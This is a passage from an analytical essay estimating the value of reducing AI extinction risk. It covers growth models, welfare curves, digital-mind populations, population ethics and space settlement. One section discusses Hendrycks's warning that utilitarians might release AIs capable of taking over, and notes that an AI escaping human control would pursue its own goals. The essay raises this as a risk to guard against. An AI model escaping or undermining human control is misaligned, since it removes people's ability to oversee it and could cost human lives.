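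*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. An economy growing by 30% a year would grow that much in about four days. The effect of data centres is small mainly because most of the equipment is imported. By the third quarter of 2026, data centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports made up about one percentage point of this. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%.

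Those estimates cover extra spending, whereas the growth models describe what an economy can produce. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the calculation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects on productivity. They think the recent pickup in American productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

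Explosive growth has not begun across the economy. This is weak evidence about whether it will, because in the models that produce explosive growth, it starts after AI has automated nearly all of production or a large part of research. The models in which some tasks are hard to automate also predict small effects at this stage. A better early test would be whether research speeds up in fields where AI does most of the work.

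Forecasts differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns several published views into growth scenarios. In the one based on the economist Daron Acemoglu's work, AI adds about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth for a decade, leaving the world 1.25% richer than it would otherwise be. In another, growth climbs to 18% a year by 2045, a rate that would multiply output a thousandfold in 42 years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects growth of about 5% a year until AI kills everyone.

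Yudkowsky's view shows why an estimate has to use the probability of explosive growth *given that humanity survives*. Someone can think explosive growth is unlikely because catastrophe would come first, and still expect it after a successful transition. In the published models, explosive growth is a serious possibility once machines can do nearly all research and physical work, but the results are too sensitive to the last unautomated tasks to give a precise probability.

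The same AI that could cause explosive growth could also cause a catastrophe. Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the worlds with the largest gains in living standards also seem to be the most dangerous. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of becoming powerful enough to make M 1,000, with a 30% risk of catastrophe. Otherwise M is 1 and the risk is 10%. Cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by three percentage points in the first case and one point in the second, so the gain in survival multiplied by M averages about 15. Averaging the two inputs separately and then multiplying them, two points by about 500, gives only 10, which leaves out a third of the value of the safety work.

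### From wealth to welfare

An extra $1,000 a year does more for someone living on $5,000 than for someone living on $500,000. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and they describe how quickly it sets in with a curvature parameter, γ. The value of one more dollar is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is a person's consumption. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption halves the value of a further dollar. If γ is 2, each doubling cuts it to a quarter. Adding up the value of all the dollars gives a person's welfare in a year, u:

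- u(c) = ū + ln c, if γ = 1
- u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), for any other γ

In the first case, log utility, welfare has no upper limit but rises slowly, because each tenfold increase in consumption adds the same amount. When γ is above 1, the last term is negative and approaches zero as consumption rises, so welfare can never exceed ū.

The constant ū determines how good it is to be alive compared with being dead, which counts as zero. Jones sets it using the amounts Americans pay to reduce their risk of dying. These imply that the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 per year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth 6.25 years of consumption, which he rounds to six.

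To use this figure, measure consumption in multiples of the American average, so that c is 1 today and u(1) is 6. Under log utility, ū is then 6, and a thousandfold rise in consumption multiplies welfare by (6 + ln 1,000)/6, or 2.15. With γ = 2, welfare is ū − 1/c, which makes ū equal to 7. Infinite consumption then multiplies welfare by only 7/6, or 1.17. The same calculation for other values of γ gives:

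| γ | Consumption × 10 | Consumption × 1,000 | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.55 | 4.86 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.38 | 2.15 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 1.23 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates of γ from people's behaviour are above 1, which favours the lower rows. Even with log utility, higher income alone could not plausibly produce M = 1,000, because consumption would have to rise by a factor of e^5,994, a number with about 2,600 digits. With γ = 0.7, consumption would have to rise by a factor of about 70 billion.

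The calibration fits poorer people badly. With γ = 2, welfare becomes negative below a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. A great many people live on less than this, and few of them would agree that their lives are worse than death. Log utility puts the zero point near $100 a year, which is more plausible. For someone who consumes $10,000 a year, a thousandfold rise in consumption multiplies welfare by 2.5 under log utility and by 2.3 with γ = 2. The multiplier for the whole world should therefore be somewhat higher than the one for the United States, if the new wealth reaches people who are poor now.

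The curve may also miss some benefits, because it is based on people's choices about money and risk in a world with today's goods. A cure for chronic pain or depression that nobody can buy today could improve life more than the curve suggests. An estimator who expects such advances can add them to M directly, but should say how much they would improve a typical year of life, because that can't be worked out from faster growth alone.

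Ordinary growth would bring much of the same benefit, only later. At its historical trend of about 2.07% a year, output rises nearly eightfold in a century. If income per person rose by the same factor, an American's welfare would be multiplied by 1.34 under log utility and by 1.15 with γ = 2. A thousandfold explosion would leave welfare higher than a century of ordinary growth would, by about 60% under log utility and about 2% with γ = 2.

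The probability of explosive growth therefore matters surprisingly little if population is fixed. If the alternative to a thousandfold explosion is a century of ordinary growth, raising the probability of the explosion from 10% to 90% raises the average welfare multiple from 1.42 to 2.07 under log utility, and from 1.15 to 1.16 with γ = 2. If the explosion also made the population a thousand times larger, the same change in probability would raise M about ninefold.

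### How much risk the growth would justify

Jones uses these welfare curves to work out how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year that society runs AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, and running AI is worthwhile until that value reaches ten. At that point, a 1% chance of losing ten years of consumption cancels out the 10% gain.

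Under log utility, it reaches ten only after consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years and involves roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it reaches ten after consumption has risen 57%, which takes 4.5 years and involves a 4% chance of extinction. With γ = 3, society should stop after 2.4 years.

The one-in-three figure is the paper's best-known result, but it depends on a risk rate that Jones made up for illustration. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop as soon as a year of life is worth five years of consumption. It is already worth six, so even people with log utility should never start.

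A second model has a single risk at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The highest risk worth taking is:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption justifies hardly more risk than growth of 10% a year, since welfare is already close to its ceiling. Jones discounts future welfare, so these percentages overstate what growth is worth to someone who counts future welfare in full. When γ is above 1, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discounting does, unless AI lengthens lives. The slower economy would eventually come close to the same ceiling, so an explosion only brings the gains forward, while extinction would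 destroy the entire future.

*The Economics of p(doom)* turns the question round and asks how much consumption society should give up to remove the risk. Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75% a year if AI does not take over economic decisions and 5–40% if it does. They let γ range from 0.7 to 2 and discount future welfare by 0.2–5% a year. With log utility, a 3% discount rate and a 10% chance of immediate extinction, society should be willing to give up the following share of consumption, every year, forever:

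| Growth after AI takes over | Share of consumption given up each year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 71% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 30% | 87.5% |
| 40% | 91% |

The share of consumption that society should give up rises with growth because extinction would destroy a richer future. But growth explains less of the share than the table suggests. Under log utility, the share is 1 − e^(−p(L + g/ρ)), where p is the risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, ρ is the discount rate, and L is the logarithm of today's consumption divided by the consumption at which life has no value. The published results imply that L is about 10.8, while growth of 30% adds only 0.3/0.03, or 10. Even with no growth, the share would be 66%. With Jones's calibration, L is 6, and the share is 54% at 5% growth and 80% at 30% growth.

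These percentages are the most that society should pay for complete safety. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth much less. At the 3% discount rate, welfare a century from now counts for only a twentieth as much as welfare today, so the figures are of little use for valuing a future that lasts thousands of centuries.

The value of L also explains why the paper's results for higher γ are so extreme. With γ = 1.5, growth of 30% and the same discount rate, Growiec and Prettner find that society should accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction, compared with 45% under log utility. An L of 10.8 means that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would have no value. With γ = 1.5, they would already have about 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so growth could add almost nothing. In Jones's calibration, welfare could still rise by up to a third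 with the same γ. Anyone who borrows a value of γ therefore also needs to check the level of consumption at which life is assumed to have no value.

### What longer lives add

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that rapid technological progress could make everyone rich and greatly extend healthy lifespans. In the table of acceptable risks, doubling life expectancy matters much more than even infinite consumption when γ is 2 or 3, because an extra year of life does not lose value the way an extra dollar does.

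On the total view, however, longer lives raise the value of a century mainly by increasing the population. Jones gives a simple case in which N people are born each year and each lives for LE years with welfare u per year. The population is N × LE, and total welfare each year is N × LE × u. Doubling LE doubles both. If births then fell by half, the population would return to its old level, and the century would contain no more years of life than before. Longer lives would then add value only if people were healthier or happier in each year.

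Combining this with the earlier figures gives a range for M without digital minds. If lives become twice as long and births stay the same, M is 2.3 with γ = 2 and infinite consumption, or 4.3 with log utility and a thousandfold rise in consumption. For the programme that cuts this century's 20% risk by a tenth, with a post-transition risk of 0.1%, the results are:

| What changes after the transition | M | Value of the programme |
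|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 20v |
| Infinite consumption, γ = 2 | 1.17 | 23v |
| Consumption × 1,000, log utility | 2.15 | 43v |
| Consumption × 1,000, log utility, lives twice as long | 4.3 | 86v |
| Consumption × 1,000, log utility, lives ten times as long | 21.5 | 430v |

The last row assumes that people live for 1,000 years, have children at the same yearly rate as now, and can support a population ten times as large. Its value would have to be nearly 50 times larger to reach the 20,000v that comes with M = 1,000, and that increase would have to come from more births or from digital minds.

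## How many digital minds there could be and how much they count

Explosive growth can raise M far more by adding minds than by making people richer. On the total view, a century with a thousand times as many equally happy minds is a thousand times as valuable. Under log utility, a thousandfold rise in income per person only about doubles the century's value. Digital minds therefore account for nearly all of the value in the largest estimates.

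### Whether a richer world would contain more minds

Thorstad argues that many estimates confuse the number of people a place could support with the number likely to live there. For most of history, more food meant more children. Industrialisation broke that link, and births worldwide have fallen from over five per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. He cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which the rate settles at 1.66 and only 20–30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe.

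If each of those people lives for 80 years, 30 billion lives come to 2.4 trillion life-years, or 3v. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would then be worth at most 0.06v. The same cut was worth 20v with a steady population of eight billion and a post-transition risk of 0.1%. Thorstad also doubts that technology will reverse the trend by making children easier to raise, since washing machines and disposable nappies did not reverse it.

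Digital minds could restore the link between output and population, because copying them takes only computers and electricity. Thorstad accepts that digital populations programmed to value expansion may be far more likely than humans to approach the largest possible population. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, so the number of such AIs could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, a population grows a thousandfold in just over two years. The trend can't continue for long, and the AIs might have no experiences, but human fertility wouldn't limit their numbers.

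Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects demand to limit the number of digital minds over the next few decades more than computing power does. Companionship can't create enough demand for trillions of them, since eight trillion would be a thousand for every person alive. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, so even a person who never slept could keep up with only 28.

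In a large population of digital minds, most would have to do research or other work, live in simulations, or exist because someone thought their lives worth creating. Research could absorb almost unlimited AI labour. But Shiller points out that AI researchers may not need a personality or lasting goals of their own, and that companies have good reason not to sell workers who look like slaves. Specialised tools that nobody would call minds might do most of the work. People might also shun or outlaw AI that resembles a person. Abundant computing power leads to a large population only if some of the uses with no natural limit involve minds.

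### From energy to a number of minds

Dividing the available power by the power each mind needs gives an estimate of how many minds computers could run. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It runs a million minds if each needs 1 kW, which is what Nvidia's B200 chip draws, or 50 million if each needs 20 W, about what a human brain uses.

Nobody knows whether one chip could run one mind, because nobody knows how much computing a mind needs. According to Shiller, the similar B100 chip performs up to 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common level of precision and draws 700 W. At that rate, leaving out the power for cooling:

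| Operations per second for one mind | Power for one mind | Minds per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 200 W | 5 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 20 kW | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 200 kW | 5,000 |

Shiller reports that the energy efficiency of chips is improving by around 40% a year. If that continued, a mind that needs 20 kW today would need 20 W in about 20 years.

Bostrom's 2003 estimate uses the middle row. He took 10¹⁷ operations a second as a typical upper estimate for the human brain and 10⁴² as the capacity of a computer powered by a whole star, which gives 10²⁵ minds per star. The 10¹³ stars of the Virgo Supercluster could then support 10³⁸ lives a century. The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ W, so a computer using all of its output would have about 40 W for each mind.

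Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, bases his estimate on energy instead. He assumes that computers can support a mind on 20 W, the same as a brain, and that 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth is available for this, which is about a hundred times the energy people use now. He estimates that the Earth could support about 140 trillion minds, but a footnote shows that he divided by 12 W. Dividing by 20 W gives 85 trillion.

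Almost all of the difference between 85 trillion and 10²⁵ minds comes from how much total energy the minds receive, since the two estimates differ by only a factor of two in energy per mind. Both figures are capacities, so Thorstad's objection applies to them. Newberry lets readers choose what share of resources goes to digital minds, and suggests a trillionth for an extremely cautious reader.

Shiller is the only one of the three to forecast how many digital minds there will be. Shiller adds up expected uses, from virtual friends to AI employees, and gets a median of 1.3 billion in 2050 and a mean of 12 billion. The mean is much higher because a few unlikely scenarios have vast numbers of simulated people and AI workers.

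A second method estimates the number of minds from the supply of chips. Its optimistic scenario reaches 284 billion minds in 2050 if 0.1% of the world's AI computing power goes to them, but it assumes that one mind needs as much computing power as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. Elsewhere Shiller supposes that a mind needs 10¹⁸ operations a second, and 0.1% of the computing power projected for 2050 would then support only about 20,000 minds. Anyone using a population estimate from such a study needs to check what it counts as one mind.

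### From minds to M

Let D be the number of digital minds, H the number of humans, p the probability that the digital minds have experiences, and w their average welfare as a fraction of a typical human's today. If humans keep their present numbers and welfare, then

**M = 1 + (D/H) × p × w**

If there are eight trillion digital minds and eight billion humans, the chance that the digital minds have experiences is 10%, and each would then have half a human's welfare, M is 1 + 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 51. These minds would use less than ten times as much energy as humanity does now if each needed 20 W, and more than 400 times as much if each needed 1 kW.

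Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth about 1,020v if post-transition risk is 0.1%, and about 100v if it is 1%. The same p and w applied to the published populations give:

| Digital minds | Number | M |
|---|---|---|
| Shiller's median for 2050 | 1.3 billion | 1.01 |
| Shiller's mean for 2050 | 12 billion | 1.08 |
| Shiller's optimistic computing scenario for 2050 | 284 billion | 2.8 |
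| Example above | 8 trillion | 51 |
| Newberry's capacity for the Earth, at 20 W | 85 trillion | 530 |

Shiller's forecasts for 2050 barely raise M, but they cover only the first few decades, and Shiller deliberately leaves out futures that AI transforms completely. Anyone who estimates M at 51 or more has to explain why the population would keep growing long after 2050.

An M of 51 is also an average of two very different possibilities. M is 1 if these minds have no experiences, which has a 90% probability in this example, and 501 if they do.

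### Whether digital minds would have experiences

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They defined a digital mind as a computer system with subjective experience, and asked only about systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one.

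Using 73% for p would raise M from 51 to 366. But the survey question was whether any such system would ever exist, whereas p is the chance that the eight trillion systems counted here have experiences. A world might contain a few thousand conscious emulations of people and trillions of unconscious AI workers. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. A p well below 73% therefore seems reasonable, though the survey doesn't support 10% in particular.

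The survey's dates need an adjustment in the other direction, because M describes a world that survives. Participants gave a 65% chance that digital minds will exist by 2100, and some of them were allowing for a catastrophe that comes first. If the risk of catastrophe this century is 20% and every catastrophe would come before the first digital mind, the 65% chance overall becomes an 81% chance given survival.

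Shiller counts systems with visible traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, which avoids the question of whether they are conscious. Shiller's report scores each of five traits from 1 to 3, squares the total and divides by 225 to get a degree of "mindedness". Even a system with the lowest score on every trait gets 11%, so these scores are unsuitable as probabilities that a system has experiences.

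An AI might also matter morally because it is autonomous, even if it feels nothing, a possibility Qureshi and Wiblin discuss with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. Mogensen suspects, but is unsure, that real autonomy requires consciousness, because a rational agent's beliefs need justification and experience may supply it. Most of Caviola and Saad's participants doubted that a system without experiences could have welfare. Readers who think such a system could still matter morally would use a higher p.

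### Copies, fast minds and part-time minds

Digital minds are harder to count than people. In Shiller's example, one model running on one group of chips holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. Counting the friends gives a hundred minds, while counting the models gives one.

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) asks whether running the same conscious life N times, identically or nearly so, is worth N times as much as running it once, or only about the same. Suppose the eight trillion minds are exact copies of a million different lives. If copies add no value, the eight trillion count as a million minds, and M falls from 51 to almost exactly 1.

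AI workers with different tasks would have different experiences, so they would probably count separately on either view. But someone trying to maximize happiness might well find the happiest life that computers can run and repeat it. Kent's question therefore matters most for futures designed to maximize welfare, which also have the largest populations.

Speed is easier to deal with, because estimates that start from energy can ignore it. A mind that runs ten times as fast as a human brain has ten years of experience in one calendar year, so it should count as ten minds if what matters is the amount of experience. It also needs about ten times the power. A gigawatt that runs a million minds at human speed could run 100,000 at ten times that speed, and either way it supports a million years of experience each year.

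Estimates that start from a count of products need a correction for idle time. A billion virtual friends, each active for six hours a week, have as much experience as 36 million minds that are always active. After weighting by active hours and mindedness, virtual friends and robot pets matter most in Shiller's median forecast, while AI workers and researchers matter most in the mean forecast.

### Whether their lives would be good

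The value used for w, half a human's welfare, is only a placeholder. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe two ways digital minds could have much stronger claims on resources than humans do. There might be a great many of them, each needing little, or individual minds might have a greater capacity to benefit than any human. Caviola and Saad asked participants about digital minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare, and most doubted that such minds would account for much of the total in the first ten years. If each of the eight trillion digital minds had a thousand times a human's welfare, M would be about 100,000.

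There is no consensus on whether w is positive, though survey responses leaned slightly that way. Hopeful participants expected designers to build minds that enjoy their lives or can change themselves to enjoy them. Others feared neglect and mistreatment, or suffering during training.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that digital lives are half as good as a typical human life and a 30% chance that they are bad to the same degree. The average w is then 0.2 and M is 21. If the chance that they are bad rises to 50%, M falls to 1. At 60%, M is −9, and the programme that cuts extinction risk does harm on the total view.

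The sign changes at about 51%, because what happens to a thousand digital minds outweighs what happens to the one human they are counted against. So an estimate with a large digital population depends on the view that digital lives are more likely to be good than bad. Safety work might affect how people treat digital minds, which would be a trajectory effect.

A law could also prevent anyone from creating digital minds. The survey's participants were divided on a moratorium until 2040 but leaned slightly in favour. A temporary moratorium would hardly change M for later centuries and might improve w, while a permanent and effective ban would reduce M to 1.

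### Other views in population ethics

All of this assumes the total view. The *average view* holds that an outcome is better the higher the average welfare of those who live in it. *Critical-level views* hold that an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some positive threshold, and worse if it is below. On the strict version of the person-affecting view used here, creating a happy person does no good.

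The table applies each view to the same eight trillion minds, with p = 10% and w = 0.5. M compares a later century with the present one, and each row uses its own view to value both.

| View | M |
|---|---|
| Total | 51 |
| Critical level at 20% of a typical human's welfare | 38.5 |
| Critical level at 40% | 18 |
| Critical level at 60% | −24 |
| Average, one century at a time | 0.95 |
| Strict person-affecting, with nobody alive now living into later centuries | 0 |

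On a critical-level view, each digital mind adds the amount by which its welfare exceeds the threshold. With the threshold at 20%, a digital mind adds 0.3 and a human adds 0.8, so the thousand digital minds per human are worth 375 humans. A 10% chance that they have experiences reduces this to 37.5. With the threshold at 60%, each digital mind subtracts from the total even though its life is worth living. Critical-level views therefore favour a smaller number of very happy minds, and the value of w matters more than the number of minds.

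On the average view, the digital minds slightly lower the century's value because they are less happy than the humans. The view is also hard to combine with V[W], which adds up the value of centuries. If the view averages over everyone who ever lives, another thousand centuries of equally happy people add nothing, and survival is worthwhile only if future lives are better than past ones.

The strict person-affecting view excludes digital minds and future generations from the calculation, but it still gives a reason to prevent extinction. If the eight billion people alive now have 40 years left on average, that is 320 billion life-years, or 0.4v. Adding two percentage points to their chance of survival is worth 0.008v. The $1 billion alignment programme from the Simple Model would save 3.2 million life-years in expectation, at about $310 each instead of $25. That is still cheap compared with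 health spending in rich countries.

Some people combine this view with the belief that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good, so a large digital population can only make the future worse. If there is a 30% chance that digital lives are half as bad as a typical human life is good, M becomes −15.

### Whether counting digital minds is dangerous

Thorstad observes that people who value large digital populations may want to put the safety of those populations first, even at the expense of humans. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks this reasoning could get everyone killed. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that many influential people at AI companies lean towards the total view, which implies that AIs should replace humans if AIs are capable of great happiness. He cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley,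 that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior.

The arithmetic supports Hendrycks. When M is 51, humans contribute 1 to the total and digital minds contribute 50. A future without humans but with just over 2% more digital minds would have a higher total, so it would be better on the total view.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which digital minds with enormous capacities for welfare receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Since 0.01% of the sunlight reaching the Earth is about as much energy as humanity uses today, keeping humans alive and comfortable would take almost nothing from the digital population. Hendrycks replies that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. He worries mainly about having to choose between securing human survival and keeping open the chance of an enormous amount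 of AI happiness. For example, voters might decide to keep humans in control of AI permanently, and some utilitarians might then release AIs capable of taking over.

In most situations, even someone who accepts the total view has strong reasons to refuse that gamble. An AI that escapes human control will pursue whatever goals it has, and there is no particular reason to expect these to include filling the world with happy minds. No one knows yet whether AIs have experiences or what would make their lives go well. If humans survive, they can find out before creating digital minds. At a post-transition risk of 0.1% per century, the future lasts a thousand centuries on average, so spending a century finding out would lose only about a thousandth of its value, while handing over control too early could lose all of it.

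This reply fails if the alternative is a permanent ban on digital minds. M would be 1 with the ban and 51 without it, so under the total view it would be worth accepting up to a 98% chance of losing everything to avoid the ban. Someone who finds that conclusion monstrous, as most people would, has to reject it on other grounds, such as people's right not to be killed or to decide their own future. The calculation of M is compatible with such limits, because it estimates only how much value a future contains and doesn't determine what people may do to others to bring that future about.

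Hendrycks would instead change the weights. He proposes "Eigenism", under which people care about others according to how closely connected they are to them. If digital minds counted for a hundredth as much as humans, M would fall from 51 to 1.5. But people living 100,000 years from now are hardly connected to anyone alive today, so Eigenism would also shrink the value of the human future. Most of the case for safety work would then rest on people alive now and their near descendants.

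Leaving digital minds out of these estimates is also dangerous. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe, and that naively trying to respect them could be a disaster for humans. The danger Hendrycks describes is a reason to limit what people do with the estimates, but it doesn't show that happy digital minds would have no value.

Reporting the human and digital parts of an estimate separately helps funders who doubt that digital minds should count, because they can use the human part alone. With M = 51 and a post-transition risk of 0.1%, for example, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 20v for the humans it saves and about 1,000v for the digital minds.

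## When space settlement starts and who else would settle

Sunlight and materials limit how many minds the Earth can hold. The Milky Way has about 200 billion stars, and if each supported only 300 million people, the galaxy would hold 6 × 10¹⁹ people, 7.5 billion times today's population. How much of that population an estimate should count depends on when settlement starts, how long it lasts, and whether someone else would have settled the same places.

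### What AI would contribute

Two of the main obstacles to interstellar travel are propulsion and keeping a crew alive for decades in a sealed ship, according to Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025). A ship run by AI needs no crew, and in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the first missions could carry only the information and machinery to start a new civilisation on arrival. They expect industry to spread through the Solar System first, which would supply the energy and factories for the launches.

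AI could also plausibly bring the start forward from a distant century to this one, though no detailed forecast supports a specific date. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects a fast-growing population of superhuman AIs to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or similarly advanced technologies within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) objects that almost nobody has worked out how long AI would take to develop any particular technology like these. It identifies only one public attempt, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could double in weeks.

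### Whether the launches are affordable

Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) gives the best-known argument that space settlement is feasible. They assume that humanity can build self-copying machines and automate any task it knows how to do. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mining equipment that throws material into space, where factories turn it into more solar collectors that beam energy back. Each batch of material takes five years to process and put into orbit, but the energy supply compounds, and Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years. The collectors then form a Dyson swarm, a cloud around the Sun that captures much of its light.

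The swarm then powers launchers that send probes to every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a replicator, which lands on an asteroid or planet and builds more machines, including copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can build an oak that makes more acorns. They also consider 500 tons, the weight of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 under much more cautious assumptions. A launcher near the Sun accelerates each probe, but the probe needs its own rocket to slow down.

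| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g replicators | Launch time, 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times assume that all of the swarm's energy goes to launches. A civilisation that used only a small share of its energy for them would take longer, but even a million years is short compared with the journey times.

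Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points of the design. Because hitting a large enough grain would destroy a probe, their plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy at the highest speed. The number needed rises exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as many dangerous grains would require more than 700 trillion probes.

The fuel needed for braking is just as sensitive to assumptions. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass* examines a doubt raised by Oliver Habryka and concludes that the achievable efficiency may determine whether settlement is feasible. In the fission design, exhaust leaves the rocket at about 4% of the speed of light. With an exhaust speed of 2%, stopping from half the speed of light would take about a million times as much mass for each replicator. The launches would then use 50 years of the swarm's output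 instead of half an hour, and more than 2,000 times the uranium that Armstrong and Sandberg think Mercury contains.

Settling the Milky Way is much easier because probes can travel more slowly. To brake from a tenth of the speed of light, the same fission rocket needs a launch mass of 12.5 kg for each kilogram that arrives, or about 156 kg if the exhaust is half as fast. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives the energy of a probe moving at a hundredth of light speed as 12.5 GWh, which implies a mass of 10 kg. The same probe would need a hundred times as much energy to reach a tenth of light speed. If the launcher wasted no energy, an economy that used 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could launch one of these probes every three seconds, or a 500-ton replicator with its braking fuel about every 19 days.

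*Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) calls energy the primary obstacle to interstellar travel, which is true for today's economy and for heavy probes travelling close to the speed of light. After explosive growth, the harder problem is probably building a replicator that still works after decades in space. An estimate that includes other stars in the Milky Way therefore relies on much safer assumptions than one that includes distant galaxies.

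### The start date and the yearly risk

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would buy 10,000 healthy life-years. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion. Tarsney deliberately set this figure very low, by assuming that all human labour for a thousand years could raise the chance by only one percentage point and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour.

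Settlement begins in the year 3022 and advances in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. An average star supports 300 million people with lives about as good as happy lives today, while the Earth goes on supporting six billion. The value of the work on existential risk is then

δ × ∫ [E + S(t)]·e^(−qt) dt

where δ is the gain in the chance of survival, E is the number of people on Earth, S(t) is the number around other stars t years after 3022, and q is the yearly rate of what Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events. After such an event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. A later catastrophe would have this effect, and so would the arrival of a civilisation that took humanity's place if humanity had already died out.

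The table shows the value of the existential risk work as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

| Nullifying events per year, q | Chance per century | With settlement | If humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.000135 | 1.3% | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 33,200 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 47 million | 0.01 |

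The long-term option is better only if q is below about 0.000135 a year. If humanity never leaves the Earth, the limit is about 0.000000012 a year, which Tarsney considers very demanding. Both limits depend on his tiny δ. If its assumed success rate is right, the $1 billion alignment programme described earlier would buy a chance 500,000 times as large as δ for each million dollars.

The results are so sensitive to q because a civilisation that lasts longer gains extra years and has more settled stars in those years. Under these assumptions, the population around other stars after t years of settlement is about 28t³ until the galaxy is full. It reaches today's world population after 660 years and is about 3,500 times as large after 10,000 years. Weighting each year's population by the chance of surviving to that year gives a total of about 170/q⁴ life-years, so dividing q by 10 multiplies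 the value by 10,000.

The start date matters much less. Delaying settlement by another 500 years lowers Tarsney's threshold only from 0.000135 to 0.000133. A delay of T years multiplies the value of settlement by e^(−qT), the chance that no nullifying event happens in the meantime. For the programme that cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%, the same settlement model adds:

| Risk per century afterwards | Settlement starts in 2100 | Settlement starts in 3100 | For comparison: no settlement, M = 1,000 |
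|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.17v | 0.02v | 80v |
| 1% | 41,000v | 37,000v | 2,000v |
| 0.1% | 414 million v | 410 million v | 20,000v |

Starting a thousand years earlier makes settlement about nine times as valuable if risk stays at 20% a century, but only 1% more valuable if risk falls to 0.1%. An early start therefore multiplies the value of settlement most when that value is small. At 20%, fewer than a quarter of civilisations last the 660 years it takes to match today's population. AI would add far more to the value of settlement by permanently lowering the risk than by bringing the first launch forward, unless humanity would never have settled space without AI.

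Settlement might lower q by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that settled star systems would be comparatively easy to defend, which would make it hard for one war to destroy them all. Tarsney, like Thorstad, expects settlement to protect mainly against natural disasters.

### How completely humanity would spread

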